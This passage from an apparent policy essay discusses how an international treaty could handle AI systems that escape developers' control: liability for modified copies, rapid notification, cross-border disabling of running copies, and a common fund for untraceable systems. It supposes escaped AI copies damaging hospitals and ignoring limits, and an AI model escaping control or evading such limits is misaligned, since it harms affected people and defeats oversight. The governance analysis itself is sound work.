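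The treaty would need to define escape so that it covers tests as well as releases. Otherwise, lawyers could argue that nobody had launched anything, as they might if a rocket broke loose from its stand. The treaty would also have to specify whether liability extends to copies that have changed, and for how long. A developer could reasonably object to paying in 2045 for something a stranger built from its model, so drafters might end the developer's liability if another person has deliberately altered the system. Compensable damage would have to include lost data and the cost of restoring it, or the Dutch hospitals would recover very little.

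Money alone would not stop a copy that is still running. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states agreed a convention that requires a state to promptly notify other countries that a nuclear accident may affect. An AI treaty could require notice within hours, along with technical information that would help other states recognise the copy. After the *Torrey Canyon* disaster, states agreed in 1969 on when a coastal state may act against a foreign ship on the high seas that threatens it with serious oil pollution. A similar rule could let an injured state disable a copy on foreign servers if the host state had not acted within a fixed time. Governments would be much more reluctant to accept this inside their own territory than at sea, and might insist that a joint team do the work.

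Building AI agents to follow treaties, as *Treaty-Following AI* proposes, might prevent some escapes, but a system that has already ignored one limit is unlikely to obey another.

A treaty that assigns liability to the state a system escaped from doesn't help when nobody can tell where the system came from. For those cases, the parties would need a common fund. They could set contributions in proportion to the computing power that each country's developers use for training, which would put most of the cost on the United States and China. Neither has much reason to agree while it expects to pay for damage to other countries' hospitals, though that could change once an untraceable system damages hospitals in its own territory.
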